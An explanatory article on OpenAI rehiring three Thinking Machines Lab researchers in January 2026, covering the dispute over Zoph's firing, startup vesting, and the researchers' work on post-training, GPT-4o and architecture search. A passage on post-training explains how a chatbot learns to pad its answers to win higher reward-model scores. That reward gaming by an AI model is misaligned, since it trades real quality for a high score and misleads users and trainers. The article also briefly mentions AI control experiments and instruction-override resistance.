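# OpenAI's rehiring of Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz in January 2026

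## Who were the people and companies involved?

On 14 January 2026 Mira Murati, chief executive of the AI startup Thinking Machines Lab, announced that the company had parted ways with its chief technology officer, Barret Zoph. An hour later Fidji Simo, who ran products and business at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that OpenAI had hired Zoph and two other Thinking Machines researchers, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz.

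All three had worked at OpenAI before, as The Information, a technology news site, pointed out, and so had Murati. Her post also named Zoph's successor, Soumith Chintala. Chintala, a long-time Meta engineer who co-created PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for building neural networks, was already on the staff. Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move* (2026) reproduced the post, in which Murati called Chintala "a major contributor to our team".

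### From OpenAI to Thinking Machines

Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer when it released ChatGPT. She became interim chief executive in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman. Neowin reports that court documents show she had been a main source of the evidence behind the board's decision, though she publicly supported Altman once most of the staff had backed him.

Mira Murati resigned from OpenAI in September 2024, saying that she wanted to "create the time and space to do my own exploration". Altman said she had told him only that morning, according to Silicon UK's *Mira Murati AI Startup Launches With Some Familiar Faces* (2025). Zoph, then a vice president of research, and Bob McGrew, another senior executive, left the same month. At the time, OpenAI was reworking its non-profit structure and raising more than $6 billion.

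By October 2024 the press had reported that Murati was in talks to raise over $100 million for a startup with no public name. She announced it as Thinking Machines Lab on 18 February 2025. Goldman (2025), in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati finally unveils her Thinking Machines Lab startup*, counted 29 employees in the announcement, at least seven of whom had worked at OpenAI. Murati was chief executive and Zoph chief technology officer. John Schulman, the chief scientist, had co-founded OpenAI and left in August 2024 for its rival Anthropic, where he stayed about five months. The other OpenAI alumni Goldman named were Lilian Weng, a former vice president; Jonathan Lachman, who had run special projects; and the research scientists Luke Metz, Sam Shleifer and Stephen Roller. Other recruits came from Meta, Google DeepMind, Character.AI and Mistral.

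Thinking Machines Lab said on its website that it existed because scientists' understanding of advanced AI lagged behind what the systems could do, a few top labs held most of the knowledge of how to train them, and users found them hard to adapt to their needs. It said it would publish papers and code often, and build systems that work alongside people "instead of focusing solely on making fully autonomous AI systems". Axios' *Mira Murati debuts Thinking Machines Lab, her AI startup* (2025) contrasted the company with Anthropic and with Safe Superintelligence, the startup of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, describing both as more single-minded in pursuing AI more powerful than humans.

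On the same website, Thinking Machines also promises models "at the frontier of capabilities" in fields such as science and programming. Such models are built by frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. So despite its different philosophy, Thinking Machines needed the same scarce people as OpenAI, its founders' former employer.

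### Two billion dollars and one product

Investors put $2 billion into that team before it had anything to sell. Thinking Machines confirmed in July 2025 that it had raised the money in a seed round, the first formal sale of shares to outside investors. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines, led by former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati, raises $2B* (2025) lists Nvidia, Accel, ServiceNow, Cisco, AMD and the trading firm Jane Street among the other backers. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, call it the largest seed round in Silicon Valley's history.

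Press reports valued Thinking Machines at either $10 billion or $12 billion at that time. The $2 billion raised in the round would explain the difference. Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025), published that June, gives $10 billion as the valuation "before the investment", and Hinchliffe (2025), in *Mira Murati’s record-breaking $2 billion seed round made the impossible possible*, reported $12 billion after the round closed. If so, the new investors bought about a sixth of the company. SiliconANGLE instead attributed the higher figure to a late increase in price. By the end of the year, Thinking Machines was discussing a further round at a reported $50 billion.

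Its first product, Tinker, came out at the start of October 2025. Developers make a language model in two stages, and knowing them helps explain both what Tinker does and what Zoph and his colleagues specialised in. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code. The resulting raw model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer a question or follow an instruction. Post-training turns it into a usable assistant: developers show it examples of good answers, train it on people's preferences between answers, and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Fine-tuning, a related term, means further training that fits an existing model to a particular task.

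Tinker is a service for post-training models that somebody else has already pre-trained. According to the launch post from Thinking Machines Lab, a researcher writes a training program in Python and chooses the data and the algorithm, while the company runs the job on its own chips and handles scheduling and breakdowns. The program uses a few basic commands, including "forward_backward", which runs the model on some data and calculates how to change its internal numbers, or weights, to improve the result, and "sample", which has the model generate text. Researchers can use these commands to write most post-training methods. For reinforcement learning, they can sample a batch of answers, score them, and use the scores in the next "forward_backward" step.

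To keep costs down, the company used a technique called LoRA, which leaves the original model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so that many customers' jobs can share the same pool of chips. The available models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and included a very large model from the Chinese Qwen family. Customers could switch from a small model to a large one by changing a single line of code.

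Tinker's early users were academic and technical groups. A Princeton team trained models to prove mathematical theorems, and a Stanford chemistry group fine-tuned a model for chemical reasoning. Berkeley researchers tested a reinforcement learning system in which several AI agents use tools over many steps. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, used Tinker for experiments on AI control, the problem of getting safe work from an untrusted model.

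In January 2026 Thinking Machines sold researchers a tool for adapting other companies' models, but had not released a general-purpose model of its own. In July it released the first one it had trained from scratch, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). Kahn and Goldman wrote that the startup had given no hint of when it would start making revenue. That is a little harsh, since the Tinker post had promised usage-based pricing within weeks of launch. Still, it is fair to say that the company's $12 billion valuation rested mostly on who worked there.

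### The first co-founder to leave

Andrew Tulloch was the first founder to leave, within days of Tinker's release. He had spent 11 years at Meta, moved to OpenAI in 2023, and then helped Murati start the company, where he was chief architect. On 10 October 2025 he told colleagues that he was leaving, and the next day the company confirmed that he was rejoining Meta. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that Tulloch had chosen "a different path for personal reasons" (Hagey and Bobrowsky, 2025, *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder departs for Meta*).

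Before hiring Tulloch, Meta had tried to buy Thinking Machines outright, and Murati had refused. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then approached more than a dozen of its engineers individually, according to CTech (2026). Press accounts put the offer to Tulloch at up to $1.5 billion over six years. Meta called that figure "ridiculous", according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*, so it is safer to treat it as a rumour than as his salary. Tulloch did not stay at Meta long, and resigned in 2026 without giving a reason.

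### Who counted as a co-founder

The better evidence supports describing two of the three returning researchers, Zoph and Metz, as co-founders of Thinking Machines, though some press reports in January 2026 gave Schoenholz the title too. Lightspeed, a venture capital firm that invested in the seed round, lists six co-founders on its page *Thinking Machines*: Murati, Schulman, Zoph, Weng, Tulloch and Metz. Basis Set, another seed investor, lists the same six under "Founders", and so does Contrary Research, the research arm of another investment firm, in its history of the company.

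Schoenholz is on none of these lists, and Goldman did not name him among the former OpenAI staff at the launch in February 2025. Kahn and Goldman, the most precise on this point, write that Zoph and Metz were "officially cofounders", while Schoenholz belonged to the "founding team" of researchers and engineers, a wider group of early staff. The Information and Outlook Business' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Takes Talent Hit* (2026) likewise describe him as a researcher.

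Thinking Machines lost half of its official founders within eleven months of its public launch, as Tulloch, Zoph and Metz all left. This matters because investors generally dislike it when founders leave.

### Applications and research at OpenAI

OpenAI's management had changed since the three left. In March 2025, Altman announced in OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) that Mark Chen, a longtime researcher at the company, had become chief research officer. Chen's job was to advance the science and "tightly integrate research and product development".

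Simo's appointment followed on 7 May. She was then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart and had sat on OpenAI's board for about a year. Her new title was CEO of Applications, and she reported to Altman, who remained chief executive of the whole company. In a message that OpenAI (2025) published, Altman told staff that Applications would unite under one head the teams that already ran the business and brought OpenAI's research to the public. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI hires InstaCart CEO Fidji Simo for major leadership role*, described its scope as all of the company's products and business operations. Research, computing infrastructure and the teams working on safety remained separate and reported directly to Altman.

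Simo joined later in 2025, and by January 2026 Chen led research and Simo led products. Zoph was to report to Simo, with Metz and Schoenholz reporting to Zoph. Although the press described all three as researchers, they returned to the product side of the company.

### Shares, vesting and the cliff

Much of what an AI company offers a recruit is stock, which the recruit comes to own over time through a schedule called vesting. A vesting cliff is an initial period during which no shares vest, so anyone who leaves before it ends gets none.

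Walker (2025) explains in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* that American startups usually vest employees' shares over four years, with a one-year cliff. Under this schedule, an employee with a $4 million grant who leaves after eleven months gets nothing. At twelve months, a quarter of the grant, $1 million, vests at once, and the rest vests over the next three years. Without a cliff, and with shares vesting every month, the employee who leaves after eleven months keeps about $917,000. Startups have used the cliff for decades to keep new staff through their first year.

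In April 2025, OpenAI cut its vesting cliff, the time new employees must work before their first shares vest, from twelve months to six. In December, about a month before OpenAI rehired the three, Simo told staff that the company was dropping the cliff entirely, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the aim was to let new employees take risks without fear of being dismissed before their first shares vested. Elon Musk's company xAI had made a similar change that summer.

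Walker, who runs the data team at Carta, a company that manages share ownership for startups, infers from the decision that OpenAI thinks it is worse to miss a good researcher than to see one leave after six months with a considerable sum. OpenAI's shares are also far easier to sell than those of an ordinary startup, which makes early vesting more valuable to employees. OpenAI expected to spend $6 billion on stock-based pay in 2025, three times what Thinking Machines had raised in its seed round.

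## What did Thinking Machines and OpenAI say happened in January 2026?

The accounts of that week mostly agree on when things happened but disagree about why. On Monday 12 January, Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz had a tense meeting with Murati about how Thinking Machines was run. On Wednesday, she fired Zoph. Metz and Schoenholz resigned that day, and OpenAI announced that it had hired all three. Murati reportedly told her staff that she fired Zoph because of his performance and conduct. Zoph says the company fired him only after it learned that he was leaving.

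### Monday's meeting

Schoenholz invited Murati to the meeting, which Zoph and Metz also attended, according to Infinity Compliance's *Twist and turns at AI startup Thinking Machines keep Valley*. By then the three men were deeply unhappy with the company's direction.

The Independent's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague* retells The Wall Street Journal's account of their argument. Zoph and two others asked for Zoph to have more power to make decisions, and Murati responded by asking why he had not been doing his job in recent months.

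Simo gave OpenAI's staff a different account of Monday, saying Zoph had told Murati that he was considering leaving. Simo was not at the meeting, so she presumably heard this from Zoph or one of his colleagues. Both accounts could describe the same conversation, since a senior employee who asks for more authority might also mention that he could go elsewhere. If so, Zoph either had not decided by Monday or did not want Murati to think he had.

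### Wednesday's announcements

Murati told her staff about the dismissal at an all-hands meeting on Wednesday. The Information, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that she said she had fired Zoph for poor performance and speaking with competitors. During the meeting, Metz and Schoenholz separately posted on the company's Slack that they were quitting.

The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* reports that their resignations caught Murati off guard. That is a little surprising, as both men had been in the room on Monday. Perhaps they had backed Zoph without saying they would leave too.

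The news leaked before either company announced it. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Is Tearing Apart His Former Colleague’s Startup* credits the technology reporter Kylie Robison with the first report. She reported that Thinking Machines had dismissed Zoph over "unethical conduct". Murati then posted on X that the company had "parted ways" with him, which could describe a resignation or a firing. She gave no reason and did not mention Metz or Schoenholz. It is unclear whether they had resigned by then, because the press reports don't give the time of the staff meeting.

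About an hour later, Simo welcomed all three men back to OpenAI, also on X. "This has been in the works for several weeks," she wrote, as quoted that evening in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). She said Zoph would report to her and the other two to him, but according to Neowin she left the details of their roles for the coming months. Zoph shared her post without mentioning the dismissal and added, "Super excited to join the team!", as Finviz shows.

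### The 58 minutes between the posts

Dataconomy reported that Simo posted 58 minutes after Murati. Anyone can check this from the ID numbers at the end of the posts' web addresses.

X builds each post's ID partly from the time of posting. In binary, the last 22 digits identify the machine that issued the ID and distinguish between posts made in the same millisecond. The digits before them count the milliseconds since a fixed moment in November 2010. Dividing the ID by 4,194,304 (2²²) and dropping the remainder leaves that count. Adding 1,288,834,974,657 converts it to Unix time, the number of milliseconds since the start of 1970.

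| Step | Murati's post | Simo's post |
|---|---|---|
| ID | 2011577319295692801 | 2011592010881446116 |
| After the shift | 479,597,406,219 | 479,600,908,966 |
| Unix time in milliseconds | 1,768,432,380,876 | 1,768,435,883,623 |
| Universal time (UTC) | 14 January, 23:13:00 | 15 January, 00:11:23 |
| San Francisco time | 14 January, 15:13:00 | 14 January, 16:11:23 |

The difference is 3,502,747 milliseconds, or 58 minutes and 23 seconds, so Dataconomy was right.

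Sources give two dates for Simo's post because midnight UTC passed between Murati's post and Simo's, while it was still Wednesday afternoon in California. Finviz's copies likewise date Murati's post 14 January and Zoph's reply to Simo 15 January. Bloomberg Law's story is timed at 1:32 a.m. UTC on 15 January, 81 minutes after Simo's post, when it was still Wednesday everywhere in the United States.

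OpenAI had clearly begun its hiring before the first of the two public posts, which were 58 minutes apart. Metz and Schoenholz had resigned only that day, yet Simo could already name their new manager. Agreeing on jobs and pay with three senior researchers normally takes much longer than an afternoon. This supports Simo's claim that OpenAI had started earlier, but does not show how much earlier.

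### Simo's memo and the further exits

Simo also sent OpenAI's staff a memo on Wednesday, which Bloomberg and Wired both reported. In the passage that Kahn and Goldman quote from Bloomberg, she wrote that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was thinking of leaving "and she fired him today". She added that staff might have seen reports that Thinking Machines had fired him for "unethical reasons", and wrote, "We do not share these concerns."

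The memo was therefore partly a reply to the leak. Simo was telling employees that OpenAI still trusted Zoph. But in the passages the press published, she did not deny any particular act or say whether OpenAI had looked into the allegations before hiring him.

On Thursday, reports emerged that at least two more Thinking Machines researchers, Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, were leaving. Kahn and Goldman write that Guy was going to OpenAI and give no destination for O'Connell. This fits The Decoder's count of five departures that week, four of them to OpenAI. Gizmodo cites a newsletter report by the journalist Alex Heath that other Thinking Machines staff were in talks with OpenAI.

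Several investors in Thinking Machines told The Information on Wednesday night that the announcement had taken them completely by surprise.

### Why did Murati fire Zoph?

The table gives each side's position on the disputed points. Most of the Thinking Machines column comes from unnamed people who described what Murati told staff. Simo and Zoph gave their versions in their own words.

| Point | Thinking Machines | OpenAI | Zoph |
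|---|---|---|---|
| How he left | Murati announced a parting of ways in public and a firing to staff | Murati fired him on Wednesday | The company terminated his employment |
| Why | Poor performance, speaking with competitors and "unethical conduct" | Simo gave no reason, but wrote that he had told Murati on Monday that he might leave | The company fired him "only after it learned I would be leaving" |
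| Whether he behaved unethically | Yes, by the accounts of what Murati told staff | "We do not share these concerns" | The company never gave him this as a reason, and any suggestion that it did is "false and defamatory" |
| When the move to OpenAI began | Murati's post did not mention it | Several weeks before 14 January | He gave the Journal no date in the remarks that The Independent quotes |

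#### Conduct

The accounts of what Murati told her staff differ. The Information reported that at the all-hands meeting she cited poor performance and speaking with competitors. The phrase "unethical conduct" comes from other reports, including one in The Information's newsletter, which also relied on an unnamed person. The Wall Street Journal reported an internal statement in which Murati cited problems with performance and conduct. These versions may describe the same remarks, with "unethical conduct" as a label for speaking with competitors, or they may refer to separate complaints.

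If the label did mean speaking with competitors, the two companies may have been describing the same events and disagreeing only about whether the talks were wrong. OpenAI was a competitor, and Simo wrote publicly that the hiring had been under way for weeks. She presented it as ordinary recruitment, but Murati could have seen it as disloyalty by her chief technology officer.

Wired reported a more serious, unverified allegation that Zoph had shared confidential company information with competitors. The Decoder's *OpenAI brings back three top researchers from Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines* and Finviz attribute it to a single person, while Gizmodo refers to "sources". None of the three says what the information was or who received it. This is a different accusation from speaking with competitors, because a person can discuss a job without revealing secrets, and sharing secrets could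 break trade-secret law.

#### Performance

Murati's complaints about Zoph's work seem to have begun before Monday's meeting. The Independent reports that, according to the Journal's sources, she had been worried about his productivity for months. He had taken a break from work in 2025 and returned that July in a technical role with fewer responsibilities. The sources also said she learned that summer about his relationship with a colleague who did not report to him.

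Zoph gave the Journal another explanation of his changed role. He said that managers in the field commonly return to technical work, and that he had done so for two months and contributed to several projects. He had also taken time off in the winter because of an illness and a death in his family. It is unclear how much of the chief technology officer's job he was doing by January.

#### Zoph's denial

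Zoph told the Journal that Thinking Machines had at no time cited to him "any performance reasons or any unethical conduct on my part" as the reason for his termination. This denial covers only what the company told him about why it fired him. It could be true even if Murati gave those reasons to everyone else at the all-hands meeting, or if she criticised his work on Monday, as the Journal reported, but did not give that as the reason when she fired him two days later. The Independent's paraphrase, that the company "never cited performance issues to him", is broader than the words the newspaper quotes.

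Simo's memo adds little independent support for Zoph's version, since she probably learned about Monday from him or from the two colleagues who left with him. On the other side, several outlets may have relied on the same few unnamed sources. Each version also suited the company behind it. Thinking Machines was trying to raise money, and a chief executive who has removed a poor performer looks stronger than one who has lost her chief technology officer to a rival. OpenAI wanted its new manager to arrive with a clean reputation.

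The timing gives Zoph's account some support. Murati had reportedly been unhappy with his work for months, but she dismissed him within two days of a meeting where, according to Simo, he said he might leave. The prospect of his departure most likely determined when she acted, even if she already had other reasons. There is too little public evidence to judge the claims about his conduct.

### What does "in the works for several weeks" mean?

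Simo's vague phrase is the main public evidence of when the recruitment began. Several weeks before 14 January would be some time in December 2025. At that point OpenAI might only have been talking to the researchers, or it might have made formal offers or already had acceptances from people waiting to give notice. It is also unclear from the phrase whether all three were involved from the start.

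The Information's newsletter reported that OpenAI had been in talks for weeks to hire all three, whereas The Decoder applied Simo's phrase to Zoph's return alone. Simo wrote "this" directly after naming the three men, so The Information's reading is more natural. But she could have written the same sentence if she had talked to Zoph for weeks and to the others for only a few days.

Metz and Schoenholz resigned on the day OpenAI announced their hiring, which suggests that they had already agreed in principle. By Simo's account, Zoph told Murati on Monday that he was "considering" leaving, which would mean he had not yet accepted an offer, unless he was playing down his plans. His own later wording, that the company learned he "would be leaving", sounds more definite. Talks may have begun in December, with OpenAI having offers ready by Monday and all three accepting that week. This sequence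 fits most of the evidence, but it is a guess, and several others would fit too.

Even if OpenAI had been recruiting Zoph for weeks, Thinking Machines could have dismissed him for cause, meaning for misconduct or for failing to do the job. A person can look for another job while doing the current one badly, and some employers would treat secret talks with a rival as misconduct. American employers can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason, but some founders' contracts let part of their unvested shares vest early if the company dismisses them without cause. Zoph's contract is not public.

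### What records would settle it?

A few documents would answer most of these questions, but private companies do not have to publish them, so they would probably become public only in a lawsuit.

- Written warnings, board minutes or messages from before 12 January would show whether Murati was already planning to remove Zoph when he raised the possibility of leaving. These matter most to the central dispute.
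- The termination letter, if there was one, would show what reason the company gave Zoph and so test his denial directly.
- OpenAI's offer letters, with the dates on which the three signed them, would show how far the hiring had got by Monday and whether all three were part of it from the start.
- Any notes or messages about Monday's meeting could show whether Zoph said that he was considering leaving or that he had decided to.
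- A recording of the all-hands meeting would give Murati's exact words, and the times of the Slack messages would show whether Metz and Schoenholz resigned before her public post.
- Records of which files Zoph opened, copied or sent could help to test the allegation about confidential information, though they would not capture anything he said aloud.

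## What had the three researchers done at OpenAI and before it?

At OpenAI, Zoph ran post-training. Metz worked in the same group from the time of ChatGPT and by 2024 was one of its two technical leads. Schoenholz co-led optimisation for GPT-4o, working on how training adjusts a model's weights. All three had come from Google Brain, a research group that Google merged with DeepMind in 2023.

OpenAI published contributor lists with several of its models. These lists are the best public evidence of who did what, although they give people's titles, not how much of the work each person did.

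| Model | Zoph | Metz | Schoenholz |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Overall training lead, reinforcement learning and alignment | Infrastructure lead and ChatML format lead, same group | Not listed |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | Post-training organization lead, with John Schulman | Post-training lead, with Liam Fedus; one of four leads for multimodal post-training infrastructure | Optimization lead, with Daniel Levy |
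| o1 (September 2024) | Executive leadership (organization) | Contributor | Not listed |

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

Zoph joined OpenAI in 2022. Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat report in *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* that he had spent six years at Google Brain, which is consistent with the 2016 date of his first well-known paper there. OpenAI named him and Metz among the contributors when it announced ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so Metz had also joined by then.

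GPT-4 followed in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the post-training work under "Reinforcement Learning & Alignment", with 23 core contributors. Schulman was the overall lead and Zoph the overall training lead. Zoph and Metz were also two of the twelve people on the group's "flagship training runs", the large final runs that produced the model OpenAI released. Both also worked on training data and safety, and Zoph helped teach the model which requests to refuse.

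One of Metz's two titles was infrastructure lead, which made him responsible for the software that training ran on. Reinforcement learning is awkward to run because sampling, scoring and updating have to keep pace with one another, and if any of them is slow, expensive chips sit idle.

ChatML, the format he led, adds special markers around each message in a conversation and labels it as coming from the developer who set the system up, the user or the assistant. A language model receives a conversation as one long string of text, and nothing in ordinary text reliably shows where the user stops and the assistant starts. With the labels in place, post-training can teach the model to treat messages from the three differently, for example by following the developer's instructions when a user asks it to ignore them.

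Shengjia Zhao, another member of this group, led work on GPT-4's reward model and left for Meta in 2025. In July, Fortune (2025) reported that Mark Zuckerberg had made him chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence group. More than a dozen former OpenAI employees had joined Meta's AI unit in the previous two months.

### What does a post-training team do?

Schulman and Zoph gave a joint talk on this at Stanford after Schulman had moved to Anthropic. Stanford HAI, the institute for human-centred AI, lists the talk's topics as training for conversational behaviour, alignment problems and large-scale deployment. According to Schulman's biography there, he co-led the post-training team from 2022 to 2024, and the team developed the models for both ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for programmers.

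The method behind the first ChatGPT is public in outline. OpenAI started with a model from its GPT-3.5 series and took it through these steps:

1. Human trainers wrote example conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. OpenAI added data from InstructGPT, an earlier model that it had trained to follow instructions, and rewrote that data as dialogue. It then trained the model to imitate the examples.
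2. Trainers chatted with the resulting model. OpenAI picked some of the model's messages at random, generated several alternatives to each and asked trainers to rank them by quality.
3. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that reads a conversation and gives the latest answer a score.
4. The chatbot wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm was proximal policy optimisation, which Schulman and colleagues had developed at OpenAI in 2017. It limits how far the model can change in a single update.
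5. OpenAI went through several rounds of this.

Reinforcement learning needs grades for more answers than people can review, so a reward model grades them instead. It usually learns from pairs of answers that trainers have compared. If it gives answer A the score a and answer B the score b, it predicts that a trainer will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of three points means about 95%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions match the trainers' choices as closely as possible.

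Much of the difficulty in post-training is that an answer can score highly without being good. If trainers tend to prefer long answers, the reward model learns to score them higher, and the chatbot learns to pad. OpenAI said at launch that ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred answers that looked thorough. A post-training team spends much of its time reading outputs, working out which part of the data caused a bad habit, and fixing it without creating another.

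This was the method in 2022, and the field has changed a lot since. The turning point was OpenAI's o1 in 2024, which the researcher Jason Wei describes as a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason in a chain of thought, meaning that it works through a problem in writing before answering. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the final answer, so developers can reward correct work directly, without modelling a trainer's preferences. When it released o3, OpenAI (2025) reported that results kept improving as it used more computing power for reinforcement learning, much as they had with pre-training. It had also trained o3 to decide when to use tools such as web search.

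By 2026 post-training involved much more engineering. That year Thinking Machines advertised for an "RL Scaling" researcher at $350,000 to $475,000 and a "Sandboxing" engineer at $300,000 to $450,000. Sandboxes are sealed-off computers in which a model can run code or practise a task without damaging anything, and large training runs need thousands of them at once. Human preferences still matter for tone, advice and writing, where no program can check the answer.

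### GPT-4o, o1 and the departures of 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. The model used one neural network for text, images and sound, and could answer speech in as little as 232 milliseconds, about as fast as a person. Zoph presented it in the launch video with Murati and Mark Chen, and had it coach him through solving the equation 3x + 1 = 4.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024), a safety report, gives some idea of what post-training meant for a voice model. OpenAI did not want GPT-4o to identify people from their voices, but it did want the model to recognise famous quotations. If someone read out "four score and seven years ago" and asked who was speaking, the model should say Abraham Lincoln. An early version correctly refused to identify a voice 83% of the time and correctly answered the legitimate questions 70% of the time. In the released version, those figures rose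 to 98% and 83% respectively. Improving both at once is hard because the easiest way to make a model refuse more bad requests is to make it refuse more requests of every kind.

The card lists Metz and Fedus as leads of post-training for the language side of the model, and Zoph and Schulman as organisational leads. So Zoph was mainly a manager by this point, while Metz still led the technical work. Zoph wrote on his website that his team worked on alignment, tool use, evaluations, ChatGPT, search and "multi-modality", which means handling images and sound as well as text.

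Schoenholz is not in the GPT-4 credits but is listed as a joint optimisation lead for GPT-4o, so he probably joined OpenAI between the two. An optimiser is the rule that turns each batch of errors into small changes to the model's weights. A bad choice of settings can waste a training run or make it collapse. Testing many settings at full size is too expensive, so researchers try them on small models and predict what will happen on the large one. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, predicting its final error on a set of test data from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

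That kind of prediction is central to scaling research. An OpenAI job advert, *RE/RS, Scaling Laws (Foundations)*, describes a group that studies how architecture, optimisation and data behave as models grow. Schoenholz's credit fits such work well, but it mentions only optimisation, and the advert does not show that he belonged to that group.

Many of Thinking Machines' early staff appear in the GPT-4o credits. Murati had hired a good part of the project's leadership, and some of those people returned to OpenAI in January 2026. The credits include all six of the startup's official co-founders, among them Andrew Tulloch as data systems lead. They also list Alexander Kirillov, who moved to Thinking Machines too, as a lead for audio post-training. TBPN Digest's *Mira Murati launches Thinking Machines with OpenAI alumni team* (2025) describes him as a co-creator of OpenAI's advanced voice mode.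 Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell, the two researchers who left Thinking Machines just after Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz, had led work on GPT-4o's architecture and its runtime software.

The three men had much less to do with o1. OpenAI credits 21 "foundational contributors" to its reasoning research, and none of the three is among them. Metz is in the general list of contributors, below the core group. Zoph is listed under executive leadership with the note "organization", which suggests he supplied people and resources.

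OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024, and Zoph left later that month. Schulman had left in August, so OpenAI lost both heads of its post-training organisation within two months. Metz also left in 2024 to join Murati, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026).

### Zoph's research at Google

Zoph first worked on machine translation at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. He then joined Google Brain through its residency, a programme for new researchers, and wrote the paper he became known for.

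In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Zoph and Quoc Le set out to automate the design of neural networks. Engineers normally choose a network's architecture (the number, size and connections of its layers) by experience and trial and error. Zoph and Le used a second neural network, the controller, to choose it instead.

The controller outputs a design as a list of choices. For each layer of an image-recognition network, these include a filter height of 1, 3, 5 or 7 and a number of filters from 24 to 64. The researchers' system then builds that network and trains it on 45,000 small pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten types of object. It measures the network's accuracy on 5,000 other pictures and cubes the result to get a reward. Cubing widens small differences between high accuracies. For example, accuracies of 95% and 96% become rewards of about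 0.857 and 0.885, so a gap of one point grows to nearly three.

The reward then changes the controller. For every choice in the list, the update is proportional to

(R − b) × ∇ log P(choice)

where P(choice) is the probability that the controller gave to that choice, ∇ is the direction in which to move the controller's weights to raise it, and b is a running average of earlier results. Choices from designs that beat the average become more likely, and choices from worse designs become less likely.

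After 12,800 designs and some further tuning of the best one, Zoph and Le had a network with an error rate of 3.65%. They reported that it was 0.09 percentage points better than the previous best model of a similar kind, and slightly faster. Their comparison also included a human-designed network with an error rate of 3.46%, so the search had caught up with expert designers but not beaten all of them. It did better on a language test, the Penn Treebank, where it found a new type of recurrent unit with a perplexity of 62.4, an improvement of 3.6. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word under a model's predictions, so lower is better.

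The search used 800 graphics chips for three to four weeks, according to a later survey, *Neural Architecture Search* (2018). That would take between 46 and 61 years on a single chip. The survey also credits Zoph and Le with making the subject mainstream. Much of the work that followed tried to reduce the computing needed. Zoph worked on this too, including on a method up to five times faster than the reinforcement learning approach.

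This paper's method is clearly related to his later job in post-training. In both, a model generates candidates, an automatic scorer rates them, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more common. In post-training, the candidates are answers instead of network designs, and the scorer is a reward model instead of an accuracy test.

His other major line of research was making language models larger without making them slower. An ordinary model uses all its parameters, or weights, on every token (a word or piece of a word). In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus and Zoph (2021) instead used a "mixture of experts", in which parts of the model exist in many parallel copies, called experts, each with its own parameters. For each token, a small router gives every expert a probability and sends the token only to the expert with the highest one. Earlier designs had generally used two or more experts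 per token. With one, the calculation per token stays about the same however many experts the model has.

The weak point is the router, which can fall into the habit of sending almost everything to a few favourites. The paper's remedy is an extra penalty during training:

α × N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

N is the number of experts, fᵢ the share of tokens that expert i receives, Pᵢ the average probability that the router gives it, and α a small constant. With 64 experts, the penalty is α if the tokens are spread evenly and 64α if one expert gets them all, so training pushes the router towards an even spread.

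With the same computing resources, the new models pre-trained up to seven times faster than comparable versions of T5, Google's standard language model at the time. Fedus, Zoph and their co-author Noam Shazeer also trained models with up to a trillion parameters and reported a fourfold speed-up over the largest T5. These models were prone to instability, which Zoph and others tried to fix in a 2022 follow-up. Mixtures of experts have since become common in large language models, including DeepSeek's. Fedus also went to OpenAI, where he and Metz led post-training for GPT-4o.

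### Metz's research

Metz wrote his best-known early paper in 2015 with Alec Radford, his colleague at a Boston startup called indico, and Soumith Chintala, then at Facebook. In January 2026, Chintala replaced Zoph as chief technology officer of Thinking Machines on the same day that Metz resigned.

The paper introduced DCGAN, a way to generate images. It built on generative adversarial networks, in which two networks are trained against each other. A generator learns to turn random numbers into pictures that pass for real photographs, and a discriminator learns to tell the two apart. This training was notoriously unstable, and the generator often produced nonsense or the same picture repeatedly.

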